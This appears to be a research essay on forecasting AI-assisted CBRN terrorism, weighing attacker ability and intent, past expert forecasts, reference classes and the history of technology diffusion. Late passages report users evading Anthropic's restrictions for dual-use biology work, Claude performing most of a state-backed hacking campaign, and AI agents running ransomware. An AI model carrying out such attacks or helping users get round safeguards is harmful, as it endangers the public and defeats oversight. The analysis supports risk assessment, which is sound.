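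Some proposals for managing the risk focus on ability. Carpenter and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, who in 2024 gave the example of an AI system that helps people make and deploy a biological weapon. He proposed that companies plan for such dangers with "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance to shut down a model that turns out to have such a capability. Such a commitment makes most sense if some people are willing to carry out an attack and lack only the ability.

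Sceptics doubt that many people want to carry out such attacks, and they don't think a chatbot would make more people willing. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told the magazine that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people don't want to do it and are busy.

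The many biologists who have never attempted an attack are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them never learn the relevant skills. Righetti estimates that only about 2,600 people a year finish a US doctorate with suitable laboratory experience. Suppose this has been true since 2001 and that none of these graduates has attempted a mass-casualty attack, which fits the public record. Together they would have had the skills for about 800,000 person-years. By the rule of three, fewer than about 4 in a million would then try in any year. Righetti counts about 150,000 such people worldwide, so even that upper bound would mean only about one attempt every two years. Judging by the attempts that came to light, the sceptics are right about trained biologists.

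But ability still matters, because the number of dangerous people is the number who are able multiplied by the share of them who are willing. If more people become able, the number of dangerous people can grow even if that share stays small. Righetti's central estimate is that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus today, and that 981,000 could if AI systems could coach them through the laboratory work and the planning. His ranges are very wide, at 23,000 to 405,000 without the coaching and 206,000 to nearly 5 million with it. If one in a million of these people tried each year, there would be one attempt about every 11 years without AI and about one every year with it. The increase in this example comes only from AI giving the means to people who were already willing.

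This assumes that newly able people would be as willing to attack as those who already were able, but they could be more or less willing. A doctorate takes years of work alongside colleagues who might notice something wrong, and it gives its holder a career to lose. If that deters scientists from attacks, their good record understates the danger from people who could skip the training. Righetti makes the opposite assumption, that a capable biologist with a doctorate is more likely to try than a capable person without one. Experiments can't settle this, because researchers can test whether volunteers become more able but can't recruit would-be attackers to measure their resolve.

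Terrorists are also better educated than the argument about able and willing people might suggest. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. Every mastermind had a degree, more than half of the attackers had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found the same preference for engineering among 335 terrorists of several ideologies. All five attacks in the first study were large and successful, so it probably overstates how educated the average terrorist is.

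Binder's data suggest much the same about CBRN attackers. He could establish the education of only 148 of the 541 people, and 54 of those 148 had done some postgraduate study, with medical subjects the most common. He still concludes that these attackers generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. Technically minded people join violent movements, but seldom with the training that a biological weapon would require. They might get more out of an AI system than complete novices would, because they are used to following technical instructions and working out why something failed.

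### Do easier means bring more attempts?

If the number of people who attempt attacks each year is fixed, AI can change only how well they do. Recent history gives this view some support. Binder finds that ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, although scientific information became much easier to find over the same period. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind, including plots, so the average of eight attacks a year since 1990 overstates the recent rate. There was no visible increase after chatbots became popular in late 2022, but this is weak evidence because the data end in mid-2024, the chatbots of that period were much less capable than today's, and plots often come to light years later.

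Attempts in the same data have never come at a steady rate. Aum Shinrikyo caused a surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Since 2021, every recorded attack has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. Because a few organisations' decisions explain most of the peaks, an average over 35 years is a poor guide to any particular year, and a rise caused by AI would be hard to distinguish from rises caused by new groups and wars.

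Plotters seem to adjust their plans to difficulty. Ackerman and Pinson report that lone actors and small cells largely fit their CBRN ambitions to their capabilities. If the match is not a coincidence and capability does shape ambition, people who become more capable will also become more ambitious, and some who now settle for a crude poison, or for nothing, would try something worse.

Plotters also switch between weapons. Binder counts 32 CBRN plots that plotters abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot instead. In 2016 a couple living in the UK planned a ricin attack and then turned to a bomb. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a plan for a chemical attack, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and returned to chemicals before the police intervened. Binder thinks many people who carried out successful conventional attacks may have first looked into CBRN weapons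 and given up, though nobody has shown this. If so, the count of known plots misses people who might have continued with CBRN weapons if an easier method had been available. Nobody knows how many of the 32 plots were abandoned because the work was too hard, rather than because the plotters lost their nerve or feared arrest, and AI would not help equally with all three.

Al-Qaeda's public statements are less helpful as evidence than its actions, because Osama bin Laden was speaking to impress an audience. In December 1998 he told Time magazine that acquiring such weapons to defend Muslims was "a religious duty", as ADF Magazine recounts. In November 2001 he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Bergen adds that in May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling allowing their large-scale use against American civilians. Duty, deterrence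 and permission are all reasons to want the weapons, and none depends on how easy they are to make. But al-Qaeda also hoped that hiring a microbiologist would be a quick and cheap start, which suggests that cost and convenience mattered to some extent, even to an organisation that claimed to be doing its duty.

Would-be attackers also lose willingness over time, which gives AI another way to affect the number of serious attempts. Righetti estimated how long they keep going, using past plots, data on how terrorists prepare, and a survey of experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy on past forecasting questions). He checked the results against studies of how soon people abandon diets and gym memberships. His rule of thumb is that about half of the remaining plotters drop out each time the effort required doubles. Of those who would put in a month, about 32% would last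 three months and 8% would last a year. He suggests that many leave because easier weapons are available.

If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many plotters would persist to the end, even if none were more determined. The survey gave a steeper drop, from 35% to 5%, which would mean seven times as many. But Righetti treats these figures as a reason for some caution about AI's effect, because most novices would give up within months, and an AI system would have to speed up the work enormously to make much difference to them.

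Greater ease of use has clearly led to more attacks with at least one other weapon, the drone. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to figures in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). This rise didn't require the cartels to become more violent. But drones are cheap and their operators see at once whether an attack has worked, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon may never find out why it is harmless.

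Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that AI-assisted planning will raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of terrorist attacks, because a plotter with an AI system gets something like a human adviser's guidance while keeping the secrecy of working alone. Their argument is mostly about ability and doesn't suggest that more people will want to attack. They have moderate confidence in this judgement, which covers only the direction of change, not its size, and depends on terrorists getting access to sufficiently capable systems. Righetti's assumed doubling for people without a biology doctorate is also a judgement. The evidence is good enough to reject a fixed attempt rate, but nobody has a measured rate to replace it.

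### How militants and scientists have used AI so far

Juelich's study of Boko Haram, published in July 2026, is based on interviews with 27 former members. According to Bergen, the group used AI to design explosives and plan attacks, and members of Islamic State came to train the group in person. None of this involved research on weapons of mass destruction.

Interviews with people who have left one group can't show how common AI use is in others. The visiting instructors suggest that even a chatbot may spread faster through a militant network when somebody demonstrates it. But an armed group that adopts AI may simply become better at bombing, so a forecaster should not count every militant with a chatbot as a potential CBRN attacker.

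This fits what specialists say about terrorists and technology in general. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that terrorists typically favour accessible and reliable technologies. In the same year, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian wrote that terrorists are not pioneers in the usual sense but are "often capable adopters". Bergen quotes both in support of a sceptical view. On this reasoning, cautious adopters can be expected to use chatbots, which are already accessible and fairly reliable. They will avoid biological weapons, which are neither, unless AI or something else makes the weapons much more dependable. Groups like Aum, which kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures, are the most likely to ignore such caution.

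*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September by the AI company Anthropic, describes five cases in which people used the company's AI system, Claude, for biological research that could support the development of weapons. Three cases concerned viruses and two mainly concerned venoms and toxins. The users had hidden that they were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. All were working scientists, several with links to state research programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The same work could also have led to vaccines, painkillers or other treatments.

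The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls several of the cases "potential plots", which goes further than Anthropic does. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody was announcing that they wanted to build a weapon and kill everybody, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced".

The amount of help varied. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards had confined him to its weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a newer model took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. These cases support what biosecurity experts told Transformer, that they worry more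 about sophisticated users than about novices. Trained people know what to ask for and can already do the laboratory work, so they can make real progress with an hour's help.

Anthropic's cases are much weaker evidence that novices are not trying. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical. Its biology safeguards are designed mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and an amateur whose request was refused at once would be unlikely to become a case study, however often this happened. Scientists in state-backed programmes also belong in a different reference class from cults and lone attackers. If any of them were working on a weapon, it would probably be for a government, so we could not infer from their numbers how many terrorists are interested.

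A company also can't easily judge intent from what people type. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, while capable users can make each question look harmless. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have been used for either medicine or weapons.

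## How have earlier forecasts of CBRN terrorism turned out?

Nobody can count the people who might use AI to attempt a CBRN attack, so forecasts depend heavily on expert judgement. Experts made many similar forecasts in the years after September 2001, and enough time has passed to check them. The best-known ones now look too alarming. It is harder to say how wrong they were, because someone who gives an attack a 30% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

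### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, collected the fullest set of numerical forecasts. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent questions to 132 security experts whose opinions he valued, several dozen of them outside the United States. He did not ask serving officials. Of the 132, 85 replied, including two former secretaries of defence and a former director of the CIA. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported the following averages, with medians in brackets.

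| Attack, as Lugar worded it | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Chance of 20 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | 50% |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | 45% |
| A major chemical weapons terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | 48% |
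| A dirty bomb that affects a major portion of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the ten-year averages. Lugar did not ask about a second decade, so the calculation assumes the same risk as in the first.

Nearly two decades later, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, wrote that none of these attacks had happened. That refutes the four experts who had been certain of a nuclear attack within ten years, but it doesn't refute the averages. The five-year estimates gave each kind of attack less than a 50% chance, although Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about nuclear weapons, suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for them to be valid.

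Booker and colleagues are harsher, calling the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because so few answered zero. This seems too strict, as an honest forecaster in 2005 could hardly have ruled out a chemical attack. Their own illustrative calculation shows how little years without an attack should change an estimate. Combining the experts' answers with the absence of attacks lowered the average ten-year probability of a nuclear attack only from 29.2% to 23.2%, though they warn that the survey is a questionable starting point for such a calculation.

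The spread of the answers is a better reason to distrust them. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation, so most of it presumably came from differences between the experts. Booker and colleagues found about three times as many answers between 50% and 59% as in the ranges on either side. Many experts probably wrote 50%, and some may have meant that they had no idea.

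Lugar added that the risk of at least one such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Combining the four medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, which is close, but Lugar said the risks were not independent.

Lugar also warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Most who cited it ignored this warning, and some misstated the results. An appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) lists a news item whose headline gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although 70% was Lugar's figure for an attack with any of the four types of weapon. A paper on terror warnings misreported the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States.

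### Would a chlorine bomb have counted?

Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off its chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, within Lugar's five-year period. The explosions caused the deaths, and Lugar's question leaves unclear whether the chemical itself had to kill people, or how many fatalities are "numerous". Islamic State later used chlorine devices dozens of times, according to Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel, but against the Iraqi military and Kurdish forces, which many people would call warfare rather than terrorism. Anyone who counts blast deaths and treats insurgent attacks as terrorism could argue that the chemical forecast came true within about two years.

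Loosely worded forecasts are almost impossible to get wrong. In May 2003, CIA analysts saw a high probability of a CBRN attack within two years. START's list averages about eight attacks and attempts a year, so at least one within two years was practically certain. If the analysts meant a mass-casualty attack, they were wrong. *CBRN Terrorism*, a START publication, counts at least 558 incidents in existing databases and reports that most did not involve genuine weapons of mass destruction.

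The meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" also affects how another famous forecast is judged. In December 2008 a US commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one. No attack of the kind it feared took place. But the forecast was correct under the broad definition in US law, which prosecutors used in April 2013 to charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, even though the bombs were made from pressure cookers.

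The commission had also said that the world might avoid an attack if it acted decisively and with great urgency. Warnings like this are hard to judge, because a warning that is heeded can prevent the event it predicts. That is a rather weak defense of this forecast, since in January 2010 the commission itself gave the US government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack.

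The astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Covid-19 killed more than a million people that year. Whether Rees was right depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which Bergen describes as an unsettled debate. If it did, his prediction came true only because it covered accidents as well as attacks. It failed as a forecast of terrorism either way, since nobody has shown that terrorists started the pandemic.

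### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, built his estimate from explicit parts. In his example, two groups are capable of nuclear terrorism, and each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one. That makes 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining what the group wants, averaged over the possible routes. The group then has a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering it:

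0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6% per attempt

This comes to 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn points out that the match with Lugar's average is a coincidence. Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation detailed and plausible. Bunn offered it as only one plausible set of numbers, and noted that other informed observers put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack on a major city anywhere from 1% to 50%. Scouras also found in *Framing the Questions* that analysts' estimates differ widely.

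The political scientist John Mueller took almost the opposite view in his 2009 book *Atomic Obsession*. He listed about 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome one after another. A group with an even chance at each would succeed about once in a million attempts, or about once in 3.5 billion if its chance at each were one in three.

| Estimate, with 0.6 attempts a year | Success per attempt | Attack within 10 years | Chance of 20 years without one |
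|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn's example | 5.6% | 29% | 50% |
| Bunn, with the chances of getting the material and of making a bomb both halved | 1.4% | 8% | 84% |
| Mueller, with even odds at each obstacle | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 175,000 | over 99.99% |

Bunn's and Mueller's estimates of the chance that an attempt succeeds differ by a factor of nearly 60,000, but this corresponds to a much smaller difference when spread over Mueller's 20 obstacles. Mueller's calculation gives a group a 50% chance of overcoming each one. To match Bunn's estimate of 5.6%, the group would need an average chance of about 87%. No one has data that could distinguish 87% from 50% for tasks that terrorists have hardly ever attempted.

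Each method also has a built-in bias. Mueller multiplies the chances as if they were independent, but a group that has overcome ten hard obstacles is probably unusually capable, and so more likely to overcome the eleventh. His result is therefore probably too low. Bunn's broad steps can leave out obstacles that he didn't think of, which would make his result too high.

There has been no nuclear terrorist attack in the 20 years since Bunn published his article. The chance of 20 years without an attack was about 50% by Bunn's numbers and nearly 100% by Mueller's, so the outcome favours Mueller by only two to one. It would take nearly 90 years without an attack to favour him by twenty to one.

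Bunn considers a policy that removes a fifth of the capable groups and cuts the chance of success for the rest by 40%. Under this policy, his model gives a ten-year risk of about 15%. (He prints 9.4% because he applied the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt.) If governments achieved something like this after 2006, the years without an attack are even weaker evidence against his original figures.

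Bunn argued that the policy conclusion holds even if the risk is much lower than he estimated. He put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1% chance over ten years gives an expected loss of $40 billion. This argument holds for an estimate 30 times lower than his, but not for Mueller's, which would give an expected loss of about $23 million a decade.

### Twenty quiet years

The years without an attack do count against the most alarming forecasts. If the true chance of an attack were 10% a year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would be 12%. At 1% a year, it would be 82%. The absence of attacks therefore favours the lower rate by nearly seven to one, and someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be 87% confident in the lower one.

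Some earlier forecasts implied annual rates close to 10%. The Graham–Talent commission judged an attack "more likely than not" within five years, which implies a chance of at least 13% a year. Lugar's combined figure of 70% over ten years implies about 11% a year. If both forecasts meant mass-casualty attacks, their failure is a reason to trust their methods less. But the forecasts covered overlapping years, so their failures are closer to one failed test than to two.

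This evidence is of little use if AI has changed the rate. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk has been 1% a year throughout, and another thinks it rose from 1% to 10% two years ago. The same 20 quiet years favour the first forecaster by only 1.2 to 1, because both give the same risk for the first 18. Experts who wrongly estimated 10% in 2005 could therefore be right to give the same estimate in 2026. Their earlier mistake is a reason to ask for better evidence this time, but it can't show that the rate has stayed the same.

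### Errors in both directions

In 2011 the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz examined why experts drew such different conclusions about CBRN terrorism from the same few cases. He sorted them into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. Mueller was an optimist, and Richard Danzig, who later led the study of Aum, was a pessimist. Koblentz argued that experts use the same mental shortcuts as the public. Some of these shortcuts lead them to overestimate the risk, some lead them to underestimate it, and others mainly make the debate worse.

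Vivid scenarios can lead people to overestimate a threat. A scenario with a named pathogen, a target city and a plausible villain feels more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. Bioterrorism exercises and novels from the years around 2001 contained many such details. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* describes some official and private scenarios of that period as ranging from very highly exaggerated to hysterical.

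People also underestimate dangers they have never experienced. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned against the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The Bush administration made this mistake before September 2001. According to Bergen, senior officials received repeated CIA warnings that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, but discounted the threat because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq.

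Koblentz's most worrying observation is that experts rarely changed their minds. The exceptions he noted were Bruce Hoffman, formerly an optimist, and Jessica Stern, formerly a pessimist, who both became pragmatists. If nearly everyone else kept their views as cases and quiet years accumulated, their forecasts may reflect their temperament more than the evidence. An analyst who averages experts' forecasts about AI should therefore look at who was on the panel.

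### Is the alarm about AI a repeat?

Bergen thinks the warnings after September 2001 were exaggerated, but that AI and synthetic biology may now make them come true. He notes that fear of Iraq giving weapons of mass destruction to terrorists helped lead the United States into a war that killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. He still expects AI to lower the barriers that kept terrorists' weapons crude.

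Bergen says that this time the alarm feels like "a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because AI industry leaders, not politicians, are raising it. He points to a public warning in June 2026 from Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They said that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures.

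Industry leaders can also benefit from their warnings. Saying that a system outperforms virologists advertises it, and can help to justify rules that large companies find easier to bear than their smaller rivals do. Carl Bialik made a similar complaint about Lugar's experts in the Wall Street Journal in 2005 (quoted by Baxter and colleagues). He thought that even well-intentioned arms experts had a natural bias towards overstating risk, because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. But companies that call their own products dangerous also invite regulation and lawsuits, and an admission against interest usually deserves some weight. Nobody outside the companies can tell which motive is stronger.

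Bergen's contrast also fits the history poorly, because experts as well as politicians overestimated the danger after 2001. The averages in Lugar's survey came from scientists, diplomats, weapons inspectors and former officials, many of whom had spent their careers on the subject. Since their expertise did not prevent the overestimate, experts' alarm today is not strong evidence by itself.

Industry leaders have access to their own systems and can measure how well they answer questions about laboratory work, so their warnings are evidence about one part of uplift. They know much less about how many people want to commit mass murder, or whether those people could do the physical work. Evidence that others can check gives Bergen better support. He cites tests in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about such weapons, and 15 provided information beyond what was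 publicly available.

Al Mauroni, an analyst of CBRN weapons policy, thinks the old overreaction has resumed. His earlier *Homeland Insecurity* criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for planning around military scenarios that did not suit civilian needs, and proposed more moderate strategies. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* applies the same scepticism to AI. In it, he relies on a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg, who argued that bioterrorism assessments contained spurious statistics, unknowable predictions and greatly exaggerated consequences.

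Mauroni accepts that an AI system without safeguards could help with some of the technical work. He doubts it would get an attacker the right pathogen or an effective way to spread it, and complains that the warnings always leave out these obstacles. Like Bergen, he notes that a rifle is the easier choice for an angry loner, and he asks why governments should spend heavily on a remote possibility when a natural pandemic is much more probable. He would rather intelligence agencies watched particular states and groups than regulators tried to set rules for AI data centres.

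Mauroni's point about spending is debatable, because some measures, such as faster vaccines, would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. He objects to treating the two as one problem.

He is most confident about intent, and challenges readers to "name one" existing terrorist group with such ambitions. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that apocalyptic cults will keep appearing. But the authorities in Tokyo could not have named such a group in 1990, even though Aum Shinrikyo had already begun its attacks there.

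## Are there better comparisons than past CBRN attacks?

In 1990, an official in Tokyo trying to judge how dangerous Aum Shinrikyo was could have compared it with Japan's other new religions, almost none of which had tried to kill anyone. She could also have compared it with apocalyptic groups that felt persecuted, or with organisations that had plenty of money, trained scientists and a leader nobody dared to contradict. Aum belonged to all of these classes. Each comparison would have led her to a different estimate, and she could not have used statistics to choose between them.

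Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it arise whether people treat probability as a frequency, a degree of belief or a physical tendency, although many people regard it as a difficulty only for the frequency definition. A forecaster who says her 2% is a judgement rather than a base rate therefore still faces the problem, because her judgement depends on what she thinks the event resembles.

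The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that still has enough cases for reliable statistics. No AI-assisted CBRN attack has killed many people, so forecasters have to broaden the class, which they can do in several directions.

If a small group used AI to help it release a contagious pathogen, the number of deaths we should expect would depend on which past events we compare it to. One comparison is bioterrorism. The 31 biological attacks that Tin and colleagues counted killed an average of 0.3 people each. Another is biological warfare, on the view that AI gives the group some of an army's expertise. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and that one led to a regional outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths. We could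 also compare the release to past epidemics, since a virus spreads the same way whoever released it. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 major epidemics with a median of 76,000 deaths, roughly 250,000 times the average for bioterrorism.

More data on any of these classes would not tell us which one the attack belongs to. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that choosing a class becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once. For instance, a car insurer can try different ways of grouping a million drivers and keep the one that predicts claims best. But the chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is a single probability, and the paper accepts that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem in that case.

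A forecaster can still reduce the error by choosing a separate reference class for each of the four quantities: the attempt rate, the success rate, severity and the effect of AI. For example, past epidemics are a reasonable basis for estimating how many people an epidemic might kill, though they don't show how many people want to start one.

### Natural pandemics and severity

Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics runs from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The average toll is 4.9 million, far above the median, because the Black Death, the plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu account for almost three-quarters of all the deaths. In the terrorism data, attacks become about 24 times rarer when the severity threshold rises tenfold. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the largest epidemics become only about four times rarer for the same increase.

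A tail that heavy would have no finite average if it had no upper limit, but a disease can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that a toll equal to the world's population, 7.7 billion, moved out to infinity while ordinary tolls barely changed. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than about 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. The average for the whole list rose from 4.9 million to 7 million.

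They also tested whether errors in the historical records could have produced the result. They randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, repeating this 10,000 times, and in a separate test dropped up to seven epidemics. The tail stayed extremely heavy. But 20% is a small allowance for ancient plagues, since their own table puts the plague of Justinian anywhere between 25 million and 100 million deaths.

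Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve, which does have a finite average, fits them equally well. A simulated sample of 72 events from that curve passed the same tests for a heavy tail as the real data. The power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

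Corral is right that the data can't determine the shape of the tail, but his curve is no more reassuring than Cirillo and Taleb's. If we exclude tolls larger than the world's population, its average is about 11 million deaths, compared with their 7 million.

The dispute over the distribution's shape matters little for estimating the chance that an epidemic kills at least 10,000 or 100,000 people. About three-quarters of the listed epidemics passed the first threshold and about half passed the second, whichever curve is fitted to the data. The shape matters much more for estimating expected deaths, because Cirillo and Taleb's adjusted average is about 90 times the median.

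All of these figures come from a list that includes only outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths, which excludes SARS. If only one deliberate release in ten killed more than 1,000 people, about 8% of releases would kill at least 10,000, instead of 76%. Forecasters who estimate severity from past pandemics without accounting for the chance that a release stays small will greatly exaggerate the danger.

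It is also not obvious how to apply past death tolls to the present. The Antonine plague of the second century killed about 3.7% of the world's population, which Cirillo and Taleb convert to 283 million deaths today. Converting every epidemic on their list in the same way raises the average toll to about 85 million. But this method ignores modern medicine, which could save more people, and modern travel, which could spread a disease around the world much faster.

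### Would a deliberate release be weaker or stronger?

Pathogens constantly jump from animals to people, but only the rare ones that spread well cause the epidemics in history books. A terrorist might get only one or two attempts, compared with the vast number of natural spillovers, so we should expect most deliberate releases to do much less harm than a famous pandemic. The Japanese attacks fit this expectation, usually causing hundreds of casualties rather than tens of thousands even though the army had a dedicated programme.

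The argument that attacks could be stronger depends on pathogens being engineered. Millett and Snyder-Beattie explain that deadlier natural diseases often spread less well, so evolution is unlikely to produce one that is extreme in every respect. No known disease combines the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality and resistance to treatment, but each exists separately, and they think advances in biotechnology might allow someone to combine them.

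Some experts evidently found this persuasive. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimate among participants was a 2% chance of human extinction by 2100 from an engineered pandemic and a 0.05% chance from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call these estimates highly subjective and probably unreliable.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried two other methods for estimating the same risk. The conference's 2% is equivalent to about 1 in 4,600 a year. A calculation based on the chance of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens gave between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year, and extending the curve for past chemical and biological terrorism gave about 1 in 700,000. The highest estimate is almost 14,000 times the lowest, which illustrates the reference class problem. The terrorism curve has the same slope as the one Clauset and colleagues fitted to 19 attacks,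 and that fit depended heavily on the disputed injury count from Tokyo. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present all these estimates as guesswork, good only for comparing orders of magnitude.

An engineered pandemic could therefore kill more or fewer people than natural ones have. Natural pandemics are still the best evidence available on how many people a contagious agent can kill once it is spreading, but they are no use for forecasting chemical or radiological attacks.

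### Dynamite and drones

Other weapons have spread from armies and industry to small violent groups, and their history may help estimate the attempt rate. In *Power to the People*, Cronin (2020) traces this process across several technologies. She argues that robotics, 3-D printing and AI are now giving ordinary people access to kinds of violence that states used to monopolise, and that states' efforts to stop this are failing.

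Dynamite is her best-documented case. In a War on the Rocks book review, Hammes (2020) describes how anarchists' successful bombings drew more people to anarchism, which led to more bombings and better tactics. The bombings kept surprising the authorities, whose own experts had failed to make such small bombs and so did not expect anyone else to use them. A forecaster who assumes a steady rate of attempts would miss this kind of feedback loop.

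Hammes also reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. This suggests that access to the material mattered a great deal and that radical pamphlets, which could travel anywhere, were not enough. AI spreads knowledge much as the pamphlets did, but it does not deliver pathogens or chemicals. On this reading, the history of dynamite is evidence that materials will remain an obstacle. However, the pattern may partly reflect geography, because factories and anarchists were both likely to be near industrial cities.

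Islamic State's drones spread faster. The DJI Phantom, a small drone that almost anyone could fly, went on sale in 2013. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq, and within months the group was regularly dropping small explosives on Iraqi troops around Mosul.

Delays like these affect what we can infer from the quiet years since chatbots appeared. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and Russian revolutionaries were using it against the tsar by 1880. Terrorists hardly used it in the first decade, so a forecaster in 1877 who expected that to continue would have been wrong.

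Both products were sold ready to use, so they are poor guides to the success rate of a biological plot. Someone who gets advice on biology from an AI system would still have to make the weapon, while a buyer of dynamite already had a working explosive. The comparison also leaves out weapons whose use did not spread. No wave of sarin attacks followed the one in Tokyo, even though newspapers all over the world covered it.

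### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Hacking is the only field where attackers have already used AI on a large scale, so it gives the most direct evidence of how quickly AI help leads to harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September that year and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

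Anthropic estimates that its AI system, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so its advantage came from having Claude run many of them at once.

In its report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic says the same way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to individuals. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and copied about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the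 work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes a group, including two Chinese undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

Some of the evidence comes from investigators outside Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that researchers at Sysdig, a security company, documented an extortion attack in late June 2026 in which an AI agent carried out much of the attack, though not every step.

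| Technology | When it became available | Early hostile use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Patented in 1867 | Attacks on the tsar by 1880 | About 13 years |
| Easy-to-fly consumer drones | 2013 | Islamic State, 2016 | About 3 years |
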